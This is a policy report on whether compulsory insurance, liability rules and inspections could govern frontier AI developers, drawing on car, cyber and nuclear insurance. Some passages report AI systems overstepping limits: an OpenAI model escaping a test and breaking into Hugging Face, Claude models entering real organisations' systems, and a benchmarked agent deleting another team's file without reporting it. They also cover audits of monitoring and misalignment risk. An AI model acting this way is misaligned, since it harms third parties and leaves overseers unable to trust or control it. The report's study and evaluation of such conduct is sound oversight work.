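Claims are a poor guide to how someone drives, because even bad drivers rarely crash. If a safe driver has a 5% chance of making a claim each year and a risky driver has a 10% chance, the chance of going five years without a claim is 77% for the safe driver and 59% for the risky one. An insurer that looks only at claims will therefore give many risky drivers the same no-claims discount as safe ones. Drivers may also pay for small repairs themselves to keep the discount, so a fall in claims doesn't necessarily mean a fall in crashes.

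Insurers can learn much more about drivers by monitoring them through a device plugged into the car or a phone app, which records things like hard braking and late-night trips. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer's voluntary programme, which monitored drivers for a short time in return for possible discounts. The data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and participants made 30% fewer claims while they were monitored than afterwards.

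So drivers can be considerably more careful when it pays, but this group largely stopped when the monitoring ended. They were also volunteers, and people who refuse monitoring might respond differently. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being monitored. By keeping the data to itself, the insurer could win safe drivers from its rivals. Jin and Vasserman estimate that if it had to share the data, it would monitor fewer people, because competitors could benefit without paying for the programme.

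How insurers pay for good driving may matter more than how much they pay. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* reports a randomised trial among customers of a large American insurer. Neither a payment at the end of the trial, much like an ordinary insurance discount, nor weekly messages comparing drivers with others reduced handheld phone use alone. Together they cut it by 15%. When the researchers paid the same total more often, and presented it as money the driver could lose, phone use fell by 21%, though the difference between the two schemes could be due to chance. The more successful scheme cost an average of $26 per driver, and doubling the money didn't improve the results.

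American law gives insurers limited reason to do more to prevent crashes. The Cato Institute article argues that insurers know more than anyone else about the risks of particular drivers, but bear only a fraction of the cost of crashes. If a policy pays at most $30,000 for a person's injuries, the insurer saves no more than that by preventing a $500,000 injury. Higher minimums would give victims more compensation and insurers more reason to prevent serious crashes. Legislators should weigh these benefits against the moral hazard that higher minimums may add.

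Insurers also try to make cars safer. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests of small SUVs this report described earlier. William Haddon, the former federal safety chief, became its president in 1969. The institute can't keep a car off the market, but it publishes ratings that buyers read and manufacturers advertise. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, a kind of crash the government's frontal test didn't cover. Only three of the first 11 cars tested earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers began to redesign their cars.

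According to the institute's own research, drivers of cars with the top rating in its older frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Some of that gap may be due to other differences between the cars or their drivers. But the institute has probably done more for safety than experience rating, and it doesn't depend on compulsory insurance. When insurers founded it, only Massachusetts, New York and North Carolina required drivers to have insurance. The industry shares the cost of the tests because a single insurer would have had little reason to pay for safer cars that also cut its rivals' claims.

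### Why insurers can price crashes

An insurer with many customers can predict quite accurately how many of them will crash, even though it can't predict which ones. Suppose it has 100,000 customers, each with an independent 5% chance of making a claim in a year. It should expect 5,000 claims, and in 19 years out of 20 the actual number will be within about 135 (less than 3%) of that. With only 100 customers, it should expect five claims but could easily get one or nine. An insurer with many small policies can therefore cover its claims from premiums with only a modest reserve.

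Because claims are frequent, an insurer also learns quickly when its prices are wrong. If it charges too little for teenage drivers, it will see the losses within a year or two and can raise their premiums. New companies can start with the industry's records, which cover hundreds of millions of drivers and vehicles over decades. Limits on American policies also help by capping what the insurer can lose in any one crash.

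The calculation works only if losses are largely independent. Car crashes mostly are, unlike the failures of an AI model that thousands of companies use at once. A collision in Fresno doesn't make one in San Diego more likely. When motor losses rise together, having more customers doesn't protect the insurer, because the extra claims grow in proportion. If an icy winter raises everyone's chance of a crash by a tenth, an insurer with 100,000 customers should expect 500 extra claims, and one with a million should expect 5,000. Insurers can absorb a bad winter because most of the extra claims are small and they can raise premiums the following year.

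## Could AI developers be required to insure?

A government could require AI developers to carry liability insurance, but at the moment insurers would sell them only a few hundred million dollars of it. The worst harms a widely used AI model might cause are rarer and less familiar than car crashes, and more likely to happen all at once. Compulsory insurance would still compensate some victims. Whether it would also make developers more careful is disputed, and much of the evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks and nuclear accidents.

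### What insurers will sell

Most business liability policies don't mention AI, so they probably cover it. That may soon change, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). More than 60 American insurers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses, and in April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the claimant mentions AI. Insurers that receive approval don't have to exclude AI losses, and AIG, which has approval, says it has no plans to do so.

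Specialists have begun to fill the gap on a small scale. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million for errors such as invented answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, covers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

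AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, warns that insurers have mostly not priced the AI agent risks they already carry. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that more than 90% of this exposure is "silent", meaning it falls under policies that neither include nor exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect fears about insurability to prove exaggerated, since insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

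### Nine conditions for an insurable risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. The Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, applied them to generative AI in 2025:

| Condition | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge when few users test outputs systematically |
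| Maximum loss | Small enough to survive | **Fails:** one fault could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | Moderate | **Fails:** fines and lawsuits can be very large |
| Frequency | Enough losses to estimate the risk | Little data so far, but probably enough in a few years |
| Information | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | **Fails:** insurers struggle to check how customers use and control AI |
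| Premium | Covers the losses but stays affordable | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Limit | High enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is socially acceptable | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
| Law | Cover is legal and the rules are clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS gives two versions of the result: AI fails on loss frequency in its list of key judgments, but on average loss in its detailed discussion. The second version is right, since *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarises the original assessment, lists maximum loss, average loss and information as the main problems. The difference matters because a shortage of incidents should ease with time, but the passage of time won't reduce the average loss.

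These are opinions more than measurements, and the full report by the Geneva Association (2025) describes its ratings as subjective. It also treats generative AI as a single risk. CSIS argues that AI losses have no stable average, and lists cases ranging from the C$812 Air Canada owed over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to systems that confidently produce falsehoods, but Anthropic settled over the pirated books it had collected for training, and the engineering firm Arup's $25 million loss, also on the list, was a fraud by criminals who used deepfakes. An insurer could price these risks separately, and might find some of them ordinary.

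Insurers' lack of information is a harder problem to dismiss. A business knows which model it uses, what it uses it for and whether anyone checks the output, but its insurer mostly has to rely on what the business says. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, those whose firms had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in AI cover than the others. If insurers can't tell these customers from the rest, they will attract too many high-risk firms and charge them too little.

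### Ten thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells AI cover to 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. It should expect 100 claims a year, totalling $10 million, so it has to charge each business at least $1,000 a year to cover them.

If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $1 million. With $13 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in about 998 years out of 1,000. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that hits them all at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 99% chance of owing nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

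To be sure it could pay, the insurer would need nearly $1 billion of capital on top of its premiums. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is about $50 million, and each business has to pay about $6,000 instead of $1,000. If losses were independent, the cost of capital would add only about $15 to each premium. More customers would not help with the shared fault, since doubling their number doubles the possible loss to $2 billion.

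Even a small correlation between losses can bankrupt an insurer. If nine-tenths of each business's risk is independent and one-tenth comes from the shared fault, the insurer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so an insurer could ignore this danger, charge a competitive price and comply with the rules until the fault occurred.

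Insurers can limit their losses by capping each policy, buying reinsurance or refusing to cover too many users of one model. The last is difficult because so many businesses rely on a few developers. CSIS thinks cyber losses spread less easily, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically reach others that use the same software. But its own example of a correlated loss is the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed millions of Windows computers.

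### Weil's proposal

Weil's plan for compulsory insurance, set out in July 2026, would require developers of frontier models to carry liability cover. Their insurers would do the work that other proposals give to independent verification organisations. The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent, so it would not need to judge the models itself. An insurer could hire its own AI specialists or pay an outside firm to evaluate the developer. It could also write safety requirements into the policy and make continued cover depend on the developer fixing faults.

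Weil argues that insurers can cover AI despite the shortage of loss data, because they need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, not the exact probability of a disaster. Insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss record, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. For AI, they could base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys the model. They would charge more when they were unsure of the risk, so a developer that was hard to assess could lower its premium by letting the insurer see more.

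On the speed of change, he points out that commercial liability policies usually last a year and cover a company's operations as a whole. Ordinary updates to a model would fall under the existing policy. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, the release of previously private weights, or capabilities beyond those already evaluated. This would deal with updates better than the fixed licences proposed for medical AI, because the insurer, with its own money at stake, would decide which changes mattered.

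The annual policy might be too slow, though, because a new model can do harm during training and testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An insurer would have to assess a large training run before it began, when there was no finished model to test.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, think governments have already tried something like this and seen it fail. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. According to their paper *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements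 every year. The market grew but did little to improve security.

Cyber insurers never got good enough data. Companies kept most attacks quiet, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers didn't expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also couldn't tell which customers were secure. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say it required a second proof of identity at login even if some of its old accounts didn't. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that brokers and customers pressed for light checks, and an insurer that asked for more risked losing business. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a hospital that spent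 $1 million on better security might pay the same premium as before.

Insurers could make money this way without making anyone safer, and sometimes they made safety harder to improve. The lawyers they supplied after an attack occasionally preferred that nobody record which protections had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. The insurers then lacked the information they needed to learn which protections worked.

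Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. Experts agree less about how to make a model safe than about how to secure a network, and insurers employ few people who could judge a model's safety. Victims may not know that AI played a part in harming them. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough for insurers to model. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require audits, tests and reports of harm, and to start early. The United States didn't pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, partly because officials had left data collection to insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff admit, however, that regulators will have many of the same difficulties in deciding which safeguards to require.

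### Would insurers of AI developers do better?

Weil's precedents, which include cyber insurance, show that insurers will cover new risks. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that premiums will reward safety, and the precedents don't show that they will.

The best reply comes from Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, which has a commercial interest in the answer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) says that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on a few protections that customers must have. AI models are also fairly cheap to test by attacking them, which nobody could do to a working nuclear reactor. Even premiums based only on size would restrain developers somewhat, because they would pay more as they deployed their models more widely. But this effect is limited, since a careful developer would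 pay the same as a reckless one of the same size.

Insuring a few big AI developers would also differ from insuring thousands of ordinary companies because each developer would pay a much larger premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6 to 10% of the coverage limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. For $300 million of cover, that is $18 million to $30 million a year. A cyber insurer can't afford to send engineers to inspect a small firm that pays a few thousand dollars, but an AI insurer could afford a permanent team for a developer paying that much.

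American Nuclear Insurers works in much this way. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. But it has a monopoly on some of the cover the law requires, so a power station can't switch to a less demanding insurer. Weil, by contrast, relies on insurers competing to price risk accurately.

Competition does little to prevent underpricing when losses are rare. Suppose a lax insurer charges half the proper price for cover against an accident with a 1% chance each year. It has an 82% chance of going 20 years without paying a claim, and in that time it may take most of its careful rivals' customers. Developers shopping for a lenient insurer would then recreate the problem Weil sees in letting them choose their own auditors, although the insurer would at least lose money if the accident happened.

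Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is therefore strong against a competitive market with modest coverage limits, where insurers can wait for claims and learn from them, but weaker against a single specialised insurer that covers a few developers for large losses. Trout proposes something close to the single insurer. Only developers of the most advanced models would have to insure. They would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more, and only against specified catastrophes that insurers normally exclude, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.

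The market wouldn't supply this insurance by itself, and Trout expects that insurers wouldn't offer cover much above $500 million. He would first encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly. American states already do something similar for drivers no insurer wants, by dividing them among the companies that sell motor insurance in the state.

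Trout would also stop a developer from using its own subsidiary as its insurer. Google and Microsoft insure some other risks this way. A very rich developer could pay a $2 billion judgment without insurance, just as a Californian car owner may deposit cash instead of buying a policy. Requiring that developer to buy insurance from another company would make victims only slightly more certain to be paid, so the main reason to require it is to have an outsider examine the developer's work and set a price based on the risk. For a start-up with few assets, ensuring that victims are paid matters at least as much.

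Nuclear power offers some evidence that a specialised insurer could price rare disasters. In the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government study put it at one in 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. But this is only one estimate, and serious accidents are so rare that luck is hard to rule out. Reactors were also far more alike than AI models are, and they changed far more slowly.

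### Losses no insurer could pay

The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no private insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. An insurer with $5 billion of capital loses the same $5 billion whether the damage is $50 billion or $16 trillion, so its premium barely reflects the larger disaster. He would therefore require insurance only for losses that private capital can pay for, and keep public oversight of the rest. Insurers would also have to publish their risk assessments and be accountable for false ones.

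He offers several ways to extend liability further. One is to make every frontier developer share the cost when any of them causes a catastrophe, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires of operators of American nuclear reactors. This would give each developer a reason to care how safely its rivals worked. CSIS describes a version from AIUC's report, in which private insurance would pay the first $500 million or so, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would be the backstop for both.

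Sharing the cost of a disaster works less well for AI than for nuclear power because there are so few AI developers. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors but perhaps half a dozen frontier developers. If six developers each owed up to $5 billion, they could raise at most $30 billion, and the pandemic cost more than 500 times as much. A disaster might also lead investors to pull out of the whole industry just when developers had to pay.

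A public backstop could cover larger losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers cut back terrorism cover, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 so that the government would share the largest losses, up to an annual cap of $100 billion. Weil suggests that Congress could set a different cap for AI. But AIUC's report warns that the terrorism scheme works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has made those it protects less careful. A backstop for AI should therefore charge developers for the protection and pay only after they and their insurers have borne substantial losses.

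Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They didn't settle until January 2024. Lawyers could argue even longer over whether a disaster was caused by a fault in the model or by a customer's misuse of it.

Weil's most unusual idea is to let courts award punitive damages for near misses. If a developer caused minor harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court could base the damages on the catastrophe it risked. A one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss would justify $1 billion in damages. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them itself. The probability would be hard to establish, because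 a jury would have to choose between experts whose estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

He also argues that measures against insurable losses, such as better security and stronger containment, would make the worst disasters less likely too. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since weak containment could lead to something much worse. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a safeguard that stops a model from helping to design a pathogen may prevent no ordinary insurance claims. An insurer whose policy did not cover catastrophes would then have little reason to demand it.

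### Who should hold the policy?

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a group advising California on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. Legislators therefore have to decide who should be liable before they decide who must insure.

With cars, a driver is usually liable and the owner buys the insurance. The nearest equivalent for AI is the deployer, which chooses what the system does and whether a person checks it. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund that doesn't exist, the airline is best placed to prevent the mistake and can insure against it cheaply. If the developer had to insure against every such error, its insurer would have to assess thousands of businesses it had never dealt with.

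But when the fault lies in the model, deployers can't repair it, and if they all insure separately, their insurers face the correlated loss in the example above. A developer's policy would turn the 10,000 claims into one very large claim. The insurer would still need the capital to pay it, but it could examine the model and demand that the developer change it.

Contracts now shift much of this cost to deployers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for certain copyright and similar claims. A company that spends $60,000 a year on the service and loses $2 million through a fault in the model could recover at most $60,000. An insurer that paid for the company's loss and then tried to recover the money from OpenAI would normally face the same limit. These terms don't bind people or companies that have no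 contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face had none, and after the attack it asked for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide when CSIS published its report.

A third party who sues a developer for negligence usually has to show that the developer took less than reasonable care, but the company holds much of the evidence. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. Trout prefers strict liability partly because of the incentives it gives insurers. Courts often judge care by the industry's usual practice, so under negligence an insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer could save money only by preventing harm or settling for less.

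*Insuring emerging risks* recommends strict liability for some AI harms. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects that the usual argument for strict liability ignores how much it would raise the cost of compensation through insurance. The objection is most serious for correlated losses, where the capital an insurer holds can cost several times as much as the expected claims. Without liability, however, victims still bear the risk.

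In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, presents a model bill that would impose strict liability only for catastrophes. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Only developers of capable general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be liable. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Deployers and users would be exempt from the new liability, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses.

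This puts the largest risks on those who can reduce them, but the threshold is abrupt. Victims of a disaster that killed 99 people and met none of the other tests would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute's summary also lists no duty to insure, so a developer could owe its victims billions and go bankrupt. Trout's mandate would add that duty, and the two would fit together well because both focus on catastrophes and frontier developers.

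A few legislators have already required cover for self-driving cars. In California, companies that test them on public roads must show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. For frontier models, Weil presents compulsory insurance as an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require it as they do for nuclear plants. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would already have to satisfy a licensed verifier, and their insurance could be checked at that stage, much as a Massachusetts driver had to satisfy the registrar.

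Open-weight models would need a different kind of insurance. Under the institute's bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions. A developer with an annual policy could go out of business in the second year and stop paying premiums while its model remained in use, so the law would have to make developers buy all five years of cover before release. Such cover would be expensive, and insurers might not offer it for the most capable models, in which case the rule would amount to a ban on publishing their weights.

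## Do vehicle inspections prevent crashes, and what would inspecting AI involve?

Insurers might inspect AI developers to protect their own money. Many governments require car owners to have a mechanic inspect the car every year or two and to repair any serious fault. These inspections find many worn brakes and bald tyres, but they probably don't prevent many crashes any more. The case for inspecting AI developers is stronger, because outsiders know so little about what developers do internally. So far, though, inspectors see only what the developers agree to show them.

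### At the garage

In Pennsylvania a mechanic checks a car's suspension, steering, brakes, tyres, lights, mirrors, wipers, fuel system, horn, bodywork and exhaust, normally once a year. When Vlahos, Lawton and colleagues (2009) wrote *Pennsylvania's Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Effectiveness Study*, about 16,000 independent garages carried out nearly 11 million inspections a year for the state, at $16 to $23 each.

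Britain inspects cars every year once they are three years old. The tester grades each fault as minor, major or dangerous. A car with a major or dangerous fault fails, and if the fault is dangerous, the owner may not drive the car until it is repaired. EU law sets a looser minimum, with a first inspection after four years and then one every two years.

Virginia's inspectors found safety problems in 19% of the 7.5 million vehicles they inspected in 2014, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2016), a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. State officials also told GAO that they didn't know how to judge some newer parts. For example, an LED brake light contains many small diodes, and the states had no guidance on how many could fail before the light became unsafe.

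More than 30 US states required vehicle inspections in 1975, when a state without a programme risked losing federal highway money. Congress relaxed that rule in 1976, and by 2015 only 16 states still had programmes. Texas stopped inspecting private cars for safety on 1 January 2025, though drivers in its largest urban areas still need an emissions test. New Hampshire's legislature voted in 2025 to abolish the state's annual inspection at the end of January 2026, and the company that ran the testing system sued over the emissions part.

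The European Commission, by contrast, proposed in April 2025 annual inspections for cars and vans more than ten years old, along with new checks on electric cars and driver-assistance systems. That December, national governments opposed the annual inspections.

### How many crashes could an inspection prevent?

GAO reports that the US Department of Transportation counts vehicle condition as a factor in only 2 to 7% of crashes, so even perfect inspections could hardly prevent a larger share. Real inspections prevent fewer, because a tyre that passes in March may be bald by November, and many owners would replace worn tyres without an inspection.

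That ceiling casts doubt on a study commissioned by Pennsylvania's transport department. Vlahos and colleagues compared fatal crashes from 2004 to 2007 in states with and without inspections, allowing for other differences between the states. They concluded that inspections saved 127 to 187 lives a year in Pennsylvania. About 1,500 people died on the state's roads each year, so inspections would have had to cut deaths by roughly 8 to 11%, which is more than the share of crashes in which vehicle condition played any part. Police may overlook some mechanical faults, but it seems likelier that states with inspections have safer roads for other reasons that the statistical model missed.

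The study's cost comparison depends on those numbers. It valued the lives saved at $737 million to $1.08 billion a year, and put inspection fees and owners' time at $267 million to $621 million. If inspections saved half as many lives as the lower estimate, the benefit would be about $368 million. That is less than the middle cost estimate of $398 million, which doesn't include repairs.

New Jersey provides a better test because it stopped inspecting cars for safety in August 2010. *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) compares it with a "synthetic" New Jersey, a mix of states that had kept inspections, weighted to resemble New Jersey as closely as possible before 2010. For annual deaths involving car failure, the mix was about 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island. If inspections had been preventing these deaths, New Jersey's should have risen relative to the mix's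 after 2010. The paper found no statistically significant difference in these deaths or in car failure's share of fatal accidents.

Hoagland and Woolley improved on earlier work by isolating accidents that involved car failure, and by assigning each accident to the state where the car was registered. But their data cover only fatal accidents, few of which involve car failure, so they could have missed a modest increase. The data also depend on police to record car failure, and Vlahos and colleagues had found those records too inconsistent between states to use in a full model.

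More recent research suggests the opposite. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* (2023) presents *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (2023), by Prithvi Acharya and colleagues, as proof that inspection saves lives. CITA, an international association of vehicle inspection bodies, partly supported the research. Comparisons across states have produced conflicting results for decades. In Hoagland and Woolley's survey of the literature, the earlier studies mostly found a benefit and the later ones mostly didn't. One explanation is that cars have become more reliable, so mechanics have fewer faults to find. I trust the New Jersey result more than Pennsylvania's, but it comes from only one state.

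### The two weeks after a truck passes

Inspecting trucks at American highway weigh stations may briefly increase their accident rate. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) linked the inspection and accident records of more than 23 million trucks from 1996 to 2018, and compared each truck's accident rate just before and just after an inspection. The rate rose by 44.6%, from about 6.4 to 9.2 accidents per 100,000 trucks, and stayed higher for at least two weeks.

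Liang's explanation is that drivers relax after an inspection because they know another is unlikely. A truck that does well in a thorough inspection can get a sticker that exempts it from further inspections for three months. After inspections, more trucks crashed without hitting another vehicle, and more accidents involved reckless driving or loose cargo. States that inspected less predictably had a smaller increase in accidents, or even a decrease.

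The comparison may undercount crashes before inspections, because a truck has to be on the road to reach a weigh station, and one that crashed badly the week before is probably in a workshop. Liang replies that truckers drive most days of the year, and also tested the result by leaving out trucks that had needed repairs after a serious accident. A harder problem is that the comparison can't show the effect of the whole programme. Drivers may be careful before an inspection because they expect one, and without any inspections they might drive all year as they now do in the fortnight after one.

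Predictable inspections can also be useful. Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott studied nearly 10 million truck inspections and found that large firms complied better before announced campaigns and for weeks afterwards, according to *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains*. They measured compliance with the rules, not accidents. Still, a company that prepares for a known date may make lasting fixes, unlike a driver, who can slow down just for that day.

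### What there is to inspect in an AI company

A car inspector needs a ramp and half an hour. What an AI auditor needs depends on the question.

| What the auditor examines | Typical question | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model behaviour | Can the model do something dangerous, and would it? | The model, ideally also a version without safeguards |
| Safeguards | Can an attacker get round them? Would the company notice? | The public product for the first question, internal monitoring systems for the second |
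| Company procedures | Does the company keep to its own safety plan? | Internal documents, staff, and a view of decisions before a release |
| Incident logs | What has already gone wrong? | Records of what models did in training, in tests and at work |

Testing a model from outside is the easiest of these, but it leaves many questions unanswered. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through the company's programming interface. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes giving the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had tested had solved. Mythos 5 solved some of those previously unsolved tasks, so METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities and had to judge them partly from past trends and from what Anthropic told it.

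An auditor can also inspect companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. Inspecting companies fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that the law should cover developers as organisations. Unlike tests of released products, it also covers models that the public can't buy.

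Incident logs may be the most valuable thing an AI company can show an inspector. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January.

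So the prospect of an outside inspection led to the discovery of an incident before the inspectors had read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. Using Claude to check for its own misconduct is cheap and perhaps unavoidable at this scale, but an outsider should recheck a random sample with a different tool.

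### METR reviews Anthropic

The fullest AI audit so far began with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company wrote about itself and published in August. The report includes a long argument about misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. Roughly, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that their known bad tendencies would do little harm, that severe unknown ones were very unlikely, and that its precautions would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

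Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July had been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

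This was a light inspection, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A comparable vehicle inspector would read only the owner's service book and pass the car largely because it was too slow to hurt anyone. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and METR says that its conclusions didn't change during the company's checks. The published criticism supports this, since a company that wanted a flattering review would have cut it.

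Access then improved a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November METR published two results from this work, both about AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

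The public could check much less of this second inspection. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered. A car owner who doubts a mechanic can have another garage check the same brakes, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's work, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement and its willingness to complain.

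In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is some evidence that reviews improve what companies write. Nobody has tried to show whether reviews also make the models safer, which would be as hard to show as it is for car inspections.

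### A tracker for released models

Tests of released models need much less cooperation. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. Researchers run new models through some or all of 17 sets of tasks, keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and publish the results. The tracker has reports on 78 models.

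*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a set of tests that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

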